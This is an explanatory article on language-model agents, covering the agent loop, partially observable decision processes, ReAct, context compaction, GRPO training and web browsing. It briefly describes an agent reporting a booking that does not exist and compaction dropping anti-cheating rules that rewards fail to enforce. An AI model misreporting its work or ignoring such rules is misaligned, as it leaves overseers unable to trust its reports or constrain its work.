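# Language-model agents that choose their own next actions: planning, tool use and measuring progress

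## What is an agent that chooses its own next action?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with a set of tools. A person gives it a goal, such as finding out why a program crashes and fixing it. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks again, until the run ends. Nobody writes down the sequence of actions beforehand, whereas the author of a conventional program settles every branch in advance. An agent also differs from a simple chatbot, which answers in one go without looking anything up or changing anything outside the conversation.

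People also use the word "agent" more loosely. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers from the AI company Anthropic, reports that some of the company's customers use the word only for systems that work alone for long periods, while others apply it to software that follows a script. Anthropic's engineers use it in a narrower sense, for systems in which the model itself directs what happens next.

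### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file or visit a website. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) define it as a function from a piece of language to a probability distribution over pieces of language. The system then draws one piece from that distribution, so the same agent with the same goal can act differently on two runs.

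Tools let a model act through the text it writes. A tool might be a web search, a file editor or a shell (the window where programmers type commands to a computer). To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. Software called the harness reads the request and carries it out. The harness also builds the model's input, returns the results and enforces the budget, a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write).

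Anthropic's January 2026 post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Small details of the harness can matter a good deal. While building a coding agent, Anthropic's engineers saw the model make mistakes with file paths relative to the current folder after the agent had moved to a different folder. They changed the tool to accept only full paths, and the mistakes stopped.

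Context, trajectory and environment state are easy to confuse. The context is all the text and images the model receives when it chooses its next action. The trajectory is the full record of one run, with its reasoning, actions and results in order. The context can be much shorter than the trajectory, because the harness may drop or summarise old material. The environment state is the actual condition of the files, database or website, regardless of what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends its run by saying that the flight is booked, but the environment state is whether a reservation exists in the database. A check that inspects the database instead of relying on the agent's message is called a verifier.

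### One task, three designs

In an invented but ordinary case, an online shop gives its members 10% off. An automated test puts goods worth 100 euros in a member's basket and checks that the total is 90, but the program returns 100. The agent's task is to make this test pass without breaking any others. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports in public Python projects, has the same two requirements.

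A programmer could write a fixed workflow for such repairs. The code runs the test, takes the file named in the error message, asks the model for a corrected version, saves it and runs the tests again, with a limit of three attempts. The model decides how to correct the file, but the programmer has already chosen the steps.

A plan-in-advance agent gets more freedom. Here the model writes the whole sequence itself before it starts:

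1. Run the test and note the error.
2. Find the function that computes the total.
3. Open the file that contains it.
4. Correct the discount formula.
5. Run the test again, then all the others.

It's a sensible plan, and many human programmers would begin the same way. But at step three, the formula in the open file turns out to be correct, so step four has nothing to work on. The formula multiplies the subtotal by one minus the discount rate, as it should, and the rate comes from somewhere else.

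*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) explains that when conditions differ from what such a plan assumed, execution can fail or the agent may have to plan again from scratch. Worse, an agent that carries out step four regardless could reduce every total by 10%. The failing test would then pass, but every customer would get the members' discount unless another test caught the error. The fixed workflow does no better, because it shows the model only the file with the correct formula. A developer could add a step that fetches settings files, but a later bug could be somewhere else the workflow doesn't check.

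A step-by-step agent commits to one action at a time and decides the next after seeing the result. Its run might go like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the failing test | Expected 90.00, got 100.00 |
| 2 | Search the code for the function that the test calls | It is in the pricing file |
| 3 | Open the pricing file | The formula is correct; the rate comes from a settings file |
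| 4 | Run one line of code that prints a member's rate | 0 |
| 5 | Open the settings file | The 10% rate has the label "members", but the pricing file looks up "member" and falls back to 0 |
| 6 | Search for other code that uses this label | The invoicing program looks up "members" |
| 7 | Change "member" to "members" in the pricing file | File saved |
| 8 | Run the failing test | It passes |
| 9 | Run all the tests | They pass |
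| 10 | End the run with a short report | |

The first three actions are the same as in the plan. Each later action depends on something that neither the programmer nor the model knew at the start. Step six was useful because the quickest repair, renaming the label in the settings file, would have fixed the total but broken the invoices.

None of this guarantees success, since the agent could have skipped step six. It also called the model ten times where the workflow might have called it once, and an early mistake can ruin every later step that depends on it. Anthropic therefore recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for open-ended tasks, where nobody can foresee how many steps are needed.

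The designs also overlap more than the example suggests. A step-by-step agent may write itself a to-do list and revise it as it goes. Shahnovsky and Dror knew of no established web agent that strictly followed a complete advance plan, so they built one. Even their agent receives the current page at every step and uses the plan as a guide. An agent without a fixed plan can therefore still plan, but any result can change what it does next.

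### The decision process in symbols

Researchers had a mathematical model of this situation long before language models existed. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that has to find its way around an office building with unreliable wheels and unreliable sensors. The model is the partially observable Markov decision process, and its parts carry over to the broken test:

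- The hidden state *s* is the environment state: every file, setting and installed program on the machine.
- An action *a* is a tool call or the decision to stop. It takes the world from *s* to a new state *s′* with some probability T(*s*, *a*, *s′*).
- An observation *o* is what comes back, such as an error message. Its probability depends on the action and on the new state.
- The history *h* is everything observed and done so far: *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂ and so on up to the latest observation. The first observation includes the goal.
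- The policy π(*a* | *h*) is the rule that gives each possible next action a probability, given the history. For a language-model agent, the model itself is the policy.
- The reward is a number that scores what happens. The simplest choice is 1 if the verifier accepts the final result and 0 if it doesn't.

Kaelbling and colleagues let rewards arrive at every step and add them up, often counting later ones for less. With a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end and no such discount, the expected sum is just a probability. The value V(*h*) is then the chance of eventual success from the present point if the agent carries on with its policy. The action value Q(*h*, *a*) is the same chance if the agent takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The two fit together as an average:

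V(*h*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *h*) · Q(*h*, *a*)

The advantage is the difference between them:

A(*h*, *a*) = Q(*h*, *a*) − V(*h*)

It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice at that point.

Suppose that after step three the model would print the rate with probability 0.5, open the settings file with probability 0.3, and rewrite the correct formula anyway with probability 0.2. These actions lead to eventual success 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, so the value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.75. Subtracting this value from each action's success rate gives an advantage of +0.15 for printing the rate, +0.05 for opening the settings file, and −0.45 for rewriting the formula. The advantages, weighted by the actions' probabilities, always add up to zero.

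Nobody knows these numbers in a real run. One can estimate them by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting successes, but this takes a lot of computation. The numbers also depend on the agent as well as the situation. If a stronger model takes over the same half-repaired program, the value goes up, even though the files haven't changed.

In the older sense, a plan is a list of actions. Kaelbling and colleagues note that such lists rarely execute as expected in an uncertain world. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of going as expected, the whole plan does so only about 60% of the time. They therefore define a plan as a mapping from situations to actions, which covers whatever may happen. A step-by-step agent has such a mapping in its model, though there is no proof that the mapping is good.

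Language models add one thing that the robot did not have: they can write out their reasoning before they act. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, split the policy accordingly. The model first produces a stretch of reasoning *z* given the history, then an action given both:

π(*z*, *a* | *h*) = π_reason(*z* | *h*) · π_exec(*a* | *h*, *z*)

The reasoning changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the history and so affects every later choice. ReAct, an influential early agent method, is built on alternating reasoning and actions in this way.

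### Why the agent sees only part of the world

The state is called "hidden" because an agent that can read a web page or a file may not see the whole state of its environment. A web page contains only what the server sends, while the stock levels, the other customers and the record of orders stay out of sight and can change between two clicks. Shahnovsky and Dror treat web browsing as a partially observable process, yet they write the page's accessibility tree (a stripped-down list of its buttons, links and text) as the state, although it is strictly an observation. Two shops can show the same confirmation page when only one of them has stored the order, which is why WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, also checks the data behind the page. Liu, Wei and colleagues warn of the same mistake more generally, noting that people often treat an agent's context as if it were the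 environment state.

An agent working on a large code base can see only part of it at once, even with permission to open every file. The project holds far more text than fits in the context, so the agent works from the few files it has chosen to read. The program's behavior also depends on which versions of other people's code the machine has installed, on its settings and on the contents of its databases. Sometimes running the program is the only practical way to find out what it does.

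So some actions are worth taking purely for the information they provide. Step four of the repair changed no files but still had the highest action value. The formalism needs no special category for such actions because, as Kaelbling and colleagues stress, every action both changes the world and yields information. For example, a robot that drives into a wall learns something about the corridor.

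An agent can accumulate information about where it is, as in a toy world of four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. The third square is the goal, the other three look identical, and one move in ten goes in the wrong direction. A robot starts on one of those three, with equal odds for each, moves east and does not find the goal. Its chances of being on the first, second and fourth squares are now 10%, 45% and 45%. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, they become about 10%, 16% and 74%. This running estimate is the robot's belief state, and if the robot computes it correctly, it contains everything in the history that is relevant to where the robot is.

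Instead of such a table, a language-model agent has the history as text, or as much of it as the harness has kept. Any estimate of the hidden state is implicit in what the model writes next. If the harness drops the line showing that the rate was 0, the agent may have to find that out again.

### Where the idea comes from

Early planning research took the opposite approach and tried to model the whole world beforehand. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a program for a robot that moves about and rearranges objects. The program represents the world as a set of logical statements. Each operator, or possible action, has a name, preconditions and effects. Pushing a box from one place to another, for instance, requires the box and the robot to both be at the first place. The effects are a list of statements to delete and a list to add, and all other statements stay unchanged. To find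 a plan, the program compares the current world model with the goal and looks for an operator that would reduce the difference. If its preconditions do not yet hold, they become the next subgoal. The program finds the full sequence of operators that leads to the goal before the robot moves.

In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a common format for planning problems, largely so that planning programs could compete on the same tasks. One part of a PDDL description lists the actions with their preconditions and effects, and the other gives the starting state and the goal.

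If the description is right and actions do what it specifies, a correct plan will work. No one can make the same guarantee for a language model. However, someone has to write the description. For the shop's broken test, that person would have had to note that the pricing file and the settings file use different labels, and anyone who knew that would already have found the bug.

Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, argued that robots should do without such descriptions because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date, he wrote, but a robot has to sense it often enough. His robots ran on layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to movement. In a robot named Allen, the lowest layer avoided obstacles, the second made it wander, and the third steered it towards distant places, using the turning of its wheels to check where it had really gone. Step-by-step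 agents also observe the world again after every action. Unlike Brooks's robots, though, they use a language model that brings a vast stock of learned knowledge to each choice, and they work in text, the kind of ungrounded symbol he wanted to be rid of. Oren Etzioni's reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, is closer to these later agents. It proposed operating systems and databases as real-world environments for agents, partly because experiments with software are cheap.

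The modern form was in place by December 2021. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model issued one command at a time to search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or stop. It started with a fresh context after each command, so its only memory was a written summary. It learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations and could take at most 100 actions per question in the tests. Judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version made 64 attempts at each question, and a second model trained on human preferences chose among them. Judges preferred the chosen answers to those from a single attempt by the same model 68% of the time, so much of the quality came from the selection.

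AutoGPT popularized the loop. Toran Bruce Richards released it on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it mainly used. Users typed in an objective and up to five sub-goals, and the program broke the work into smaller tasks and worked on them using web browsing and file tools. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was also unreliable. It would lose track of what it had done and repeat the same sub-task endlessly, while its user paid for every call to the model.

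In late 2026, step-by-step agents write and debug software, research questions on the web, handle customers' requests and operate desktop programs through screenshots and mouse clicks. In January, Anthropic already described all these uses as common at scale. By then, language models' scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 40% to more than 80% in a year. Researchers have since turned to harder measures such as the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

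## How does the loop turn a goal into the next action?

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so before every action the harness has to give it the goal, the rules, the available tools and the history of the run. A turn is one pass through the loop.

### One turn, step by step

Most of a turn is bookkeeping, which Bolin (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The first context starts with a system message, the tool descriptions and general instructions for the model. Codex then adds the agent's permissions (such as which folders it can write to and when it must ask first), any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The user's request comes last. Each message has a role that determines how much weight it should get. System messages rank highest, followed by the developer's, the user's and then the model's own earlier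 messages.

A tool description is a short piece of JSON, a text format for structured data. For the shop's failing discount test, a simplified version of Codex's shell tool would be enough:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "shell",
  "description": "Runs a command and returns what it prints.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "command": {"type": "string", "description": "What to run"},
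      "workdir": {"type": "string", "description": "Folder to run it in"},
      "timeout_ms": {"type": "integer", "description": "Time limit"}
    },
    "required": ["command"]
  }
}
```

The model reads this description as part of its context, so the design of the fields affects how it uses the tool. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives the example of a to-do list tool whose status field accepts only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed", which hints at how to use the tool. Descriptions also take up space in the context, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaves some out until the model searches for them.

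The model now writes some reasoning, perhaps that it should reproduce the failure before reading any code, and then a tool call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": "{\"command\": \"pytest test_discount.py\", \"workdir\": \"/shop\"}",
  "call_id": "call_17"
}
```

At this point nothing has happened outside the model. The harness first parses the call and checks that the JSON is well formed, that a tool named "shell" exists, and that the required field is present. Then it runs the command and appends the output to the context, with the same call number so that the model can match the result to the request. Here the output shows that the test expected 90.00 and got 100.00. The harness treats this call as successful because the tool ran the test and returned what it printed.

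Finally, the harness checks whether to stop. In Codex, the loop ends when the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call. Other harnesses have a "finish" action, and a harness can also end a run that has used up its budget. None of these rules checks whether the discount is correct, so an agent can stop too early or too late.

Errors also return to the model as text. If the folder "/shop" doesn't exist, the model receives the operating system's error message and can list the folders and try again. This only works if the message reaches the model, and the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools, was for a while ambiguous about whether it should. A proposal to amend the standard uses the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. The tool's description can specify the format of a date but not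 that the date must be in the future, so a well-formed call can still fail. If the connecting software treats this failure as a protocol error, it intercepts the message and the model doesn't receive the explanation. According to the proposal, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same failing request three times. The standard's maintainers accepted the change, so such input errors now go to the model.

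### ReAct: actions that change only the context

WebGPT, the 2021 browsing system, issued its commands without writing out any reasoning in between. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, added the reasoning by enlarging the set of actions. If A is the set of things the agent can do in its environment and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent now chooses from A ∪ L. They call a choice from L a thought. It leaves the environment as it was and brings back no observation, but it does extend the context *c*:

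*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thoughtₜ)

A thought might split the goal into parts, keep track of which parts are finished, or recall that desk lamps are usually on desks.

Yao and colleagues first tried this without any training. They put a few handwritten example trajectories into the context of PaLM-540B, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, and had it solve new problems in the same style. For comparison, they deleted either the thoughts from the examples (actions only) or the actions and observations (reasoning only). In HotpotQA, the model had to answer questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In FEVER, it had to decide whether Wikipedia supported a claim, refuted it, or did neither. For both, it could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as examining a sheet of paper under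 a desk lamp, in a house that may have more than 50 places to look.

| PaLM-540B, % correct or successful | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 | – |

On the question-answering tasks, adding thoughts to actions raised scores by only about two points, and on HotpotQA the agent with Wikipedia did slightly worse than the model reasoning from memory. To see why, Yao and colleagues read 50 failures from each method. The model without tools had invented facts or reasoning in 56% of its failures, and ReAct in none. Poor reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% without tools, and in these the agent often repeated the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned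 nothing useful. Because the two methods failed in different ways, switching between them worked better than using either one alone.

The household results were much better. The 71% comes from the best of six sets of examples. The average was 57%, and even the worst set reached 48%, more than the best result for actions alone. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the success rate rose from 30.1% to 40.0%, compared with 59.6% for human experts.

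Evidence is mixed on whether the thoughts cause the improvement. When Yao and colleagues replaced them with narrower comments, limited to the state of the house and what remained to do, the best result fell from 71% to 53%. In a short account of the project, also titled *ReAct*, Yao and Cao (2022) describe a household run that failed after the model wrote a false thought. When a person corrected two of the thoughts, the agent finished the task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts explain the gains, and attributes the success on tasks such as ALFWorld to how closely the examples resembled the test problem. It reports that neither alternating thoughts with actions nor the specific content of the thoughts explained the gains, and that changes as trivial as using synonyms in the examples could hurt performance.

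That dispute is about models that had to pick up the format from a few examples, whereas today's models learned it in training. Liu and colleagues describe the change as moving successful reasoning and tool-use strategies into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In Codex, for instance, a single model response can contain reasoning followed by a tool call. Examples may now even be a hindrance, as Anthropic reports that they restrict what its newest models try. Its engineers removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on their coding evaluations.

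### When the history outgrows the context

Every thought, tool call and result makes the context longer. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the history comes to 400,000 tokens. A model's context window is the most tokens it can handle in one call, counting input and output together. GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens, so this run would fill it. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have windows of a million tokens.

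The total traffic is far larger because the harness resends the history on every turn, which adds up to about 40 million tokens over 200 turns. Bolin explains that caching reduces the computation by letting the server reuse its earlier work on the unchanged part of the input, if that part comes at the very beginning. An early version of Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which prevented this reuse. When a user changes the working folder partway through a run, Codex leaves the outdated message in place and appends a correction, so the earlier input stays unchanged.

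A bigger window doesn't remove the problem either. Anthropic's 2025 guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the context grows. This happens partly because the model relates every token to every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of pairs, and partly because training data contains fewer long texts than short ones. The decline is gradual, and its size depends on the model.

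The crudest remedy is truncation, which drops the oldest material. This can remove the original request or the record of a repair that has already failed. A more selective version keeps the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces old tool results with a placeholder. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. At that proportion, keeping only the last ten results would shrink the 400,000-token history to roughly 81,000 tokens, and the history would then grow more slowly.

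Lindenbauer and colleagues compared this masking with written summaries on SWE-bench Verified. With the full history, Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 53.4% of the tasks at $1.29 per task. It solved 54.8% at $0.61 with masking and 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries. The differences in score are well within the margin of error. Both methods reliably cut costs, but they sometimes lowered the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when it could reason before acting, dropped from 40.4% to 36.4% with masking and to 31.4% with summaries. Masking is safest for results that the agent can fetch again, such as the contents of a file. If a web page has changed, the agent can't recover the version it first read.

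### What a summary leaves out

Summarising, which engineers call compaction, is now the usual approach. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that seven of them use a language model to summarise the history once the context passes some threshold, then continue from the summary instead.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent's performance drops when its history is compressed. The researchers started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. Claude Opus 4.8 did the web research and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex did a smaller set of office tasks. Averaged over twelve summarising models, the agents finished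 only 56.7% of the tasks. They finished the most with summaries from Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and the fewest with summaries from Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%).

These conditions are harsh. The agent got only as many actions as the original run had needed from that point, so a single detour could make it fail, and compression to a tenth is severe when the average coding history was only 8,800 tokens. The failures are still informative. The agent tended to repeat work until its budget ran out when a summary omitted something, and to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as established. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a case analysis of coding agents, explains the second problem by pointing out that a summary is a new text in a different voice, which can change what appears settled, what appears important and how cautious the agent should be.

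Compaction appeared to do much less harm on longer tasks with a looser limit. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs from scratch and train small language models, with compaction triggered at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower on reproducing papers when compaction came early, with 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. The samples are small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, so the study could have missed a modest loss.

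Compaction affected the instructions more than the scores. In the program-building tasks, the first message contained three rules against cheating: don't copy the reference program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, Salle and colleagues found that compaction dropped instructions on how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can work out what it was building by rereading its half-finished program, but the program doesn't contain prohibitions that appeared only in the conversation. A developer who looks only at task scores could easily miss the lost instructions.

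An agent can often recover from losing earlier results, but this takes extra checks. *SkillHorizon* (2026) looked at steps that depended on earlier results. The agent's work passed its first check 84.5% of the time when those results were still in the context, and 77.2% when compaction had removed them. Further attempts reduced the gap to 1.9 points but took twice as many extra checks. This is a correlation, and the steps that lost their inputs may have been harder anyway.

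A lossy summary is better than none for an agent that would otherwise run out of context. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that compaction helped a 27-billion-parameter model resolve 12.3 percentage points more of its long coding sessions, though the benefit disappeared under a tight time limit. The best amount of compression varies by model. In *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), a trained context manager kept more of the raw history for stronger agents and compressed more often for weaker ones. *CTXAgent* (2026) gives the model tools for managing its own context, on the grounds that only the model can determine when it no longer needs a file. That seems sensible for capable models, but earlier work found that open-weight models didn't detect on their own when their context had deteriorated.

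### Notes and sub-agents

Agents can also keep information in files outside the context. Anthropic describes a Claude agent that kept maps, a list of achievements and exact tallies over thousands of steps while playing Pokémon. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued the game.

The coding tasks in *CompAct-Bench* show that files can preserve much of an agent's progress even when nobody intends them as notes. Chen and colleagues restarted some agents three quarters of the way through a repair with the half-repaired program but no history or summary. These agents completed 71.9% of the tasks, against 15.6% for agents that started from the original files. Adding a summary to the half-repaired program raised this to 86.1%. In web research, agents did worse the later they were interrupted. Success fell from 52.9% when the interruption came a quarter of the way through to 34.6%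 at three quarters, because most of what the agents had found existed only in the context.

Notes preserve only what the agent wrote down, and they help only if the agent rereads them. But when Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, scores did not improve. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

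In a stricter design, the harness decides what to save and when to read it. In *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), an agent builds engineering simulations from a plan that an engineer has approved. At set points, the harness discards the context and builds a new one from structured records, which include failed attempts so that the agent won't repeat them. The agent passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems, and the context stayed within bounds however long the run was. This design is somewhat less flexible, since somebody must know in advance what kinds of records the work will need.

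Sub-agents divide the history instead of compressing it. The main agent gives a narrow task, such as searching the documentation, to a second agent that starts with an empty context. According to Anthropic, the second agent may read tens of thousands of tokens but return a report of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000. Anthropic found that this worked substantially better than a single agent on complex research. But the report is also a summary, so it can omit or distort things as compaction can, and the main agent has never seen the material behind it. Lei and colleagues list poor hand-offs of this kind among the known failures of multi-agent systems.

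### Learning from trajectories

The harness determines what the model receives, but the choice of action comes from the model's training. The simplest method is imitation. A developer collects good trajectories and adjusts the model to make each recorded action more probable given the history before it, which means maximising

Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

WebGPT learned its browser commands this way from human demonstrations. For ReAct, Yao and colleagues avoided most of the human labour by having PaLM-540B generate the trajectories. They kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer and trained smaller versions of PaLM on them. On HotpotQA, the trained 8-billion-parameter version then beat every method that used the 62-billion version without training, and the trained 62-billion version beat every method that used the full 540-billion version without training. Training the same models on bare questions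 and answers worked much worse. Yao and colleagues explain that answers teach a model to memorise facts, while trajectories teach it how to look them up.

A model trained by imitation learns what the demonstrator did, including any pointless steps, and gets no information about what to avoid. It may also get little practice recovering from its own mistakes if the demonstrations rarely include similar ones.

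Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the results of its own attempts. If the only reward is the verifier's 1 or 0 at the end of an attempt, nobody has to demonstrate the right steps, but the training method has to use that single number to decide whether to make each action more or less likely.

In principle, each action should get its advantage, the difference between its chance of success and the policy's average at that point. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the value that this calculation needs. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the rest of the group. In its standard form, the advantage of attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ is

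Âᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the agent attempts the discount repair eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes every action in the two successful attempts more probable and every action in the six failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers.

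If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The tasks therefore have to be ones the model fails sometimes but not always. A success also counts for more when it is rare, and a single success in eight would get +2.65.

The full objective limits how far a single update can go. Let ρᵢ be the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. For each attempt, GRPO maximises

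min(ρᵢÂᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âᵢ)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The clip function holds the ratio between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a successful attempt up to 20% more probable improves the objective, but going beyond that brings no further gain.

### The credit problem

GRPO gives the same number to every action in an attempt. Suppose that in one of the two successes, the agent rewrote the correct discount formula, noticed that the totals were now wrong, and restored the formula before finding the mismatched labels. The rewrite gets +1.73, the same as the discovery that solved the problem. In one of the failures, the agent may have found the mismatch quickly and then broken the invoices by renaming the label in the settings file. Finding the mismatch then gets −0.58, even though it was a useful step.

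Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel. If a quarter of the attempts succeed with or without a certain step, such as opening the same file twice, that step's average credit is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. Rewriting the correct formula lowers the chance of success, so its average credit is negative. But the averaging takes many attempts, and any single group can be badly misleading. All the actions in a 200-action run get the same credit, even if only one of them mattered.

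A reward of zero also doesn't penalize a step, so a reward that depends only on the final result doesn't train the model to drop a harmless but useless step unless the step uses up budget that the agent needed. One response is to score individual steps as well, which requires a way to judge them before the outcome is known.

Training can also give summaries credit for the outcome. Salle and colleagues note that Cursor includes compaction in the reinforcement learning for its coding model, Composer, so the model practises working from its own summaries. This should favour summaries that preserve what the agent needs to pass the final check. But if the check doesn't cover a rule such as "don't use the internet", a summary that omits the rule can earn as much reward as one that keeps it.

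## How do agents browse the web and run code?

Agents use both a browser and a command line through tool calls. A command prints text that the model can read directly, but a web page is laid out for human readers, so the harness first has to convert it.

### How a web page reaches the model

A server sends a page as HTML, the markup that a browser turns into a visible layout. The harness can strip out the markup and pass only the words to the model. This takes little compute and is often good enough for reading an article, but it also removes the buttons and form fields, and a table may lose the structure that connects each number to its row.

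The accessibility tree keeps the buttons and fields. Browsers build it for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. For a lamp in an online shop, part of it might look like this:

```
[21] heading 'Desk lamp'
[24] text '39.00 euros'
[27] textbox 'Quantity'
[31] button 'Add to basket'
```

The agent replies with an action such as `type [27] 2`, `click [31]` or `scroll down`, and the harness finds the element with that number. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) chose this format to train a model that simulates websites, because it conveys a lot of information in little text and also works for desktop programs. But a button that shows only an icon may have no name in the tree if the page's developers didn't give it one, and the tree of a long page can run to many thousands of tokens. The numbers can also change if the page reloads between two actions, so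 31 may then refer to a different button.

A screenshot avoids some of these problems. In one version, the harness draws a numbered box around everything clickable and the model picks a number. In the other, the model gets the bare image and answers with coordinates, such as a click 210 pixels from the left and 237 from the top. The number of tokens depends on the size of the image instead of the amount of text. In its documentation for the Claude models of 2024 and 2025, Anthropic estimated this number as width times height in pixels, divided by 750, so a screenshot of 1,280 by 800 pixels uses about 1,365 tokens. A screenshot shows only the visible part of the page, and each scroll takes another action and another image. Typical errors are misreading small text and clicking slightly off target. In the numbered version, boxes can also cover each other on a crowded page.

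Early vision models handled bare screenshots badly. When Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in 2024, GPT-4 completed 12.2% of the tasks from the accessibility tree. GPT-4V, the version that accepted images, completed 5.3% from bare screenshots and 11.8% from screenshots with numbered elements. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that depend on pictures, GPT-4V with numbered screenshots did better than GPT-4 with text alone, completing 16.4% of the tasks compared with 7.3%.

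Current models are much better at working from screenshots alone. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. These programs draw much of their interface as a picture, so the cells of a spreadsheet aren't in the page's source. The agents received only screenshots, and a program checked the files they saved. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% at maximum effort. Five of the models tested, including Terra, Opus and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. In each of the seven models that the firm audited, misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the lost points. Most of the points the leading models lost were on two tasks that required them to follow a drawn line.

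### Looking things up and acting on a site

An agent that only needs information may not need a full browser. A search tool returns titles and short excerpts, a second tool fetches the text of a promising page, and the agent keeps searching and reading until it has an answer. Most mistakes only waste time or lead to a wrong answer.

Ordering the lamp is different because the agent has to log in, fill in forms and change somebody else's data. It also can't safely repeat every action. If a search times out, the agent can run it again, but if the page freezes after a click on "Place order", a second click may buy a second lamp. The safe next action is to check the list of orders.

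*Web Bench*, from the browsing-agent company Skyvern, divides its 5,750 tasks on 452 websites into the two kinds of work, which it calls READ and WRITE. A single success rate for browsing can hide the difference, since an agent can be excellent at research and still be unsafe to use unsupervised on a checkout page.

### A program as a single action

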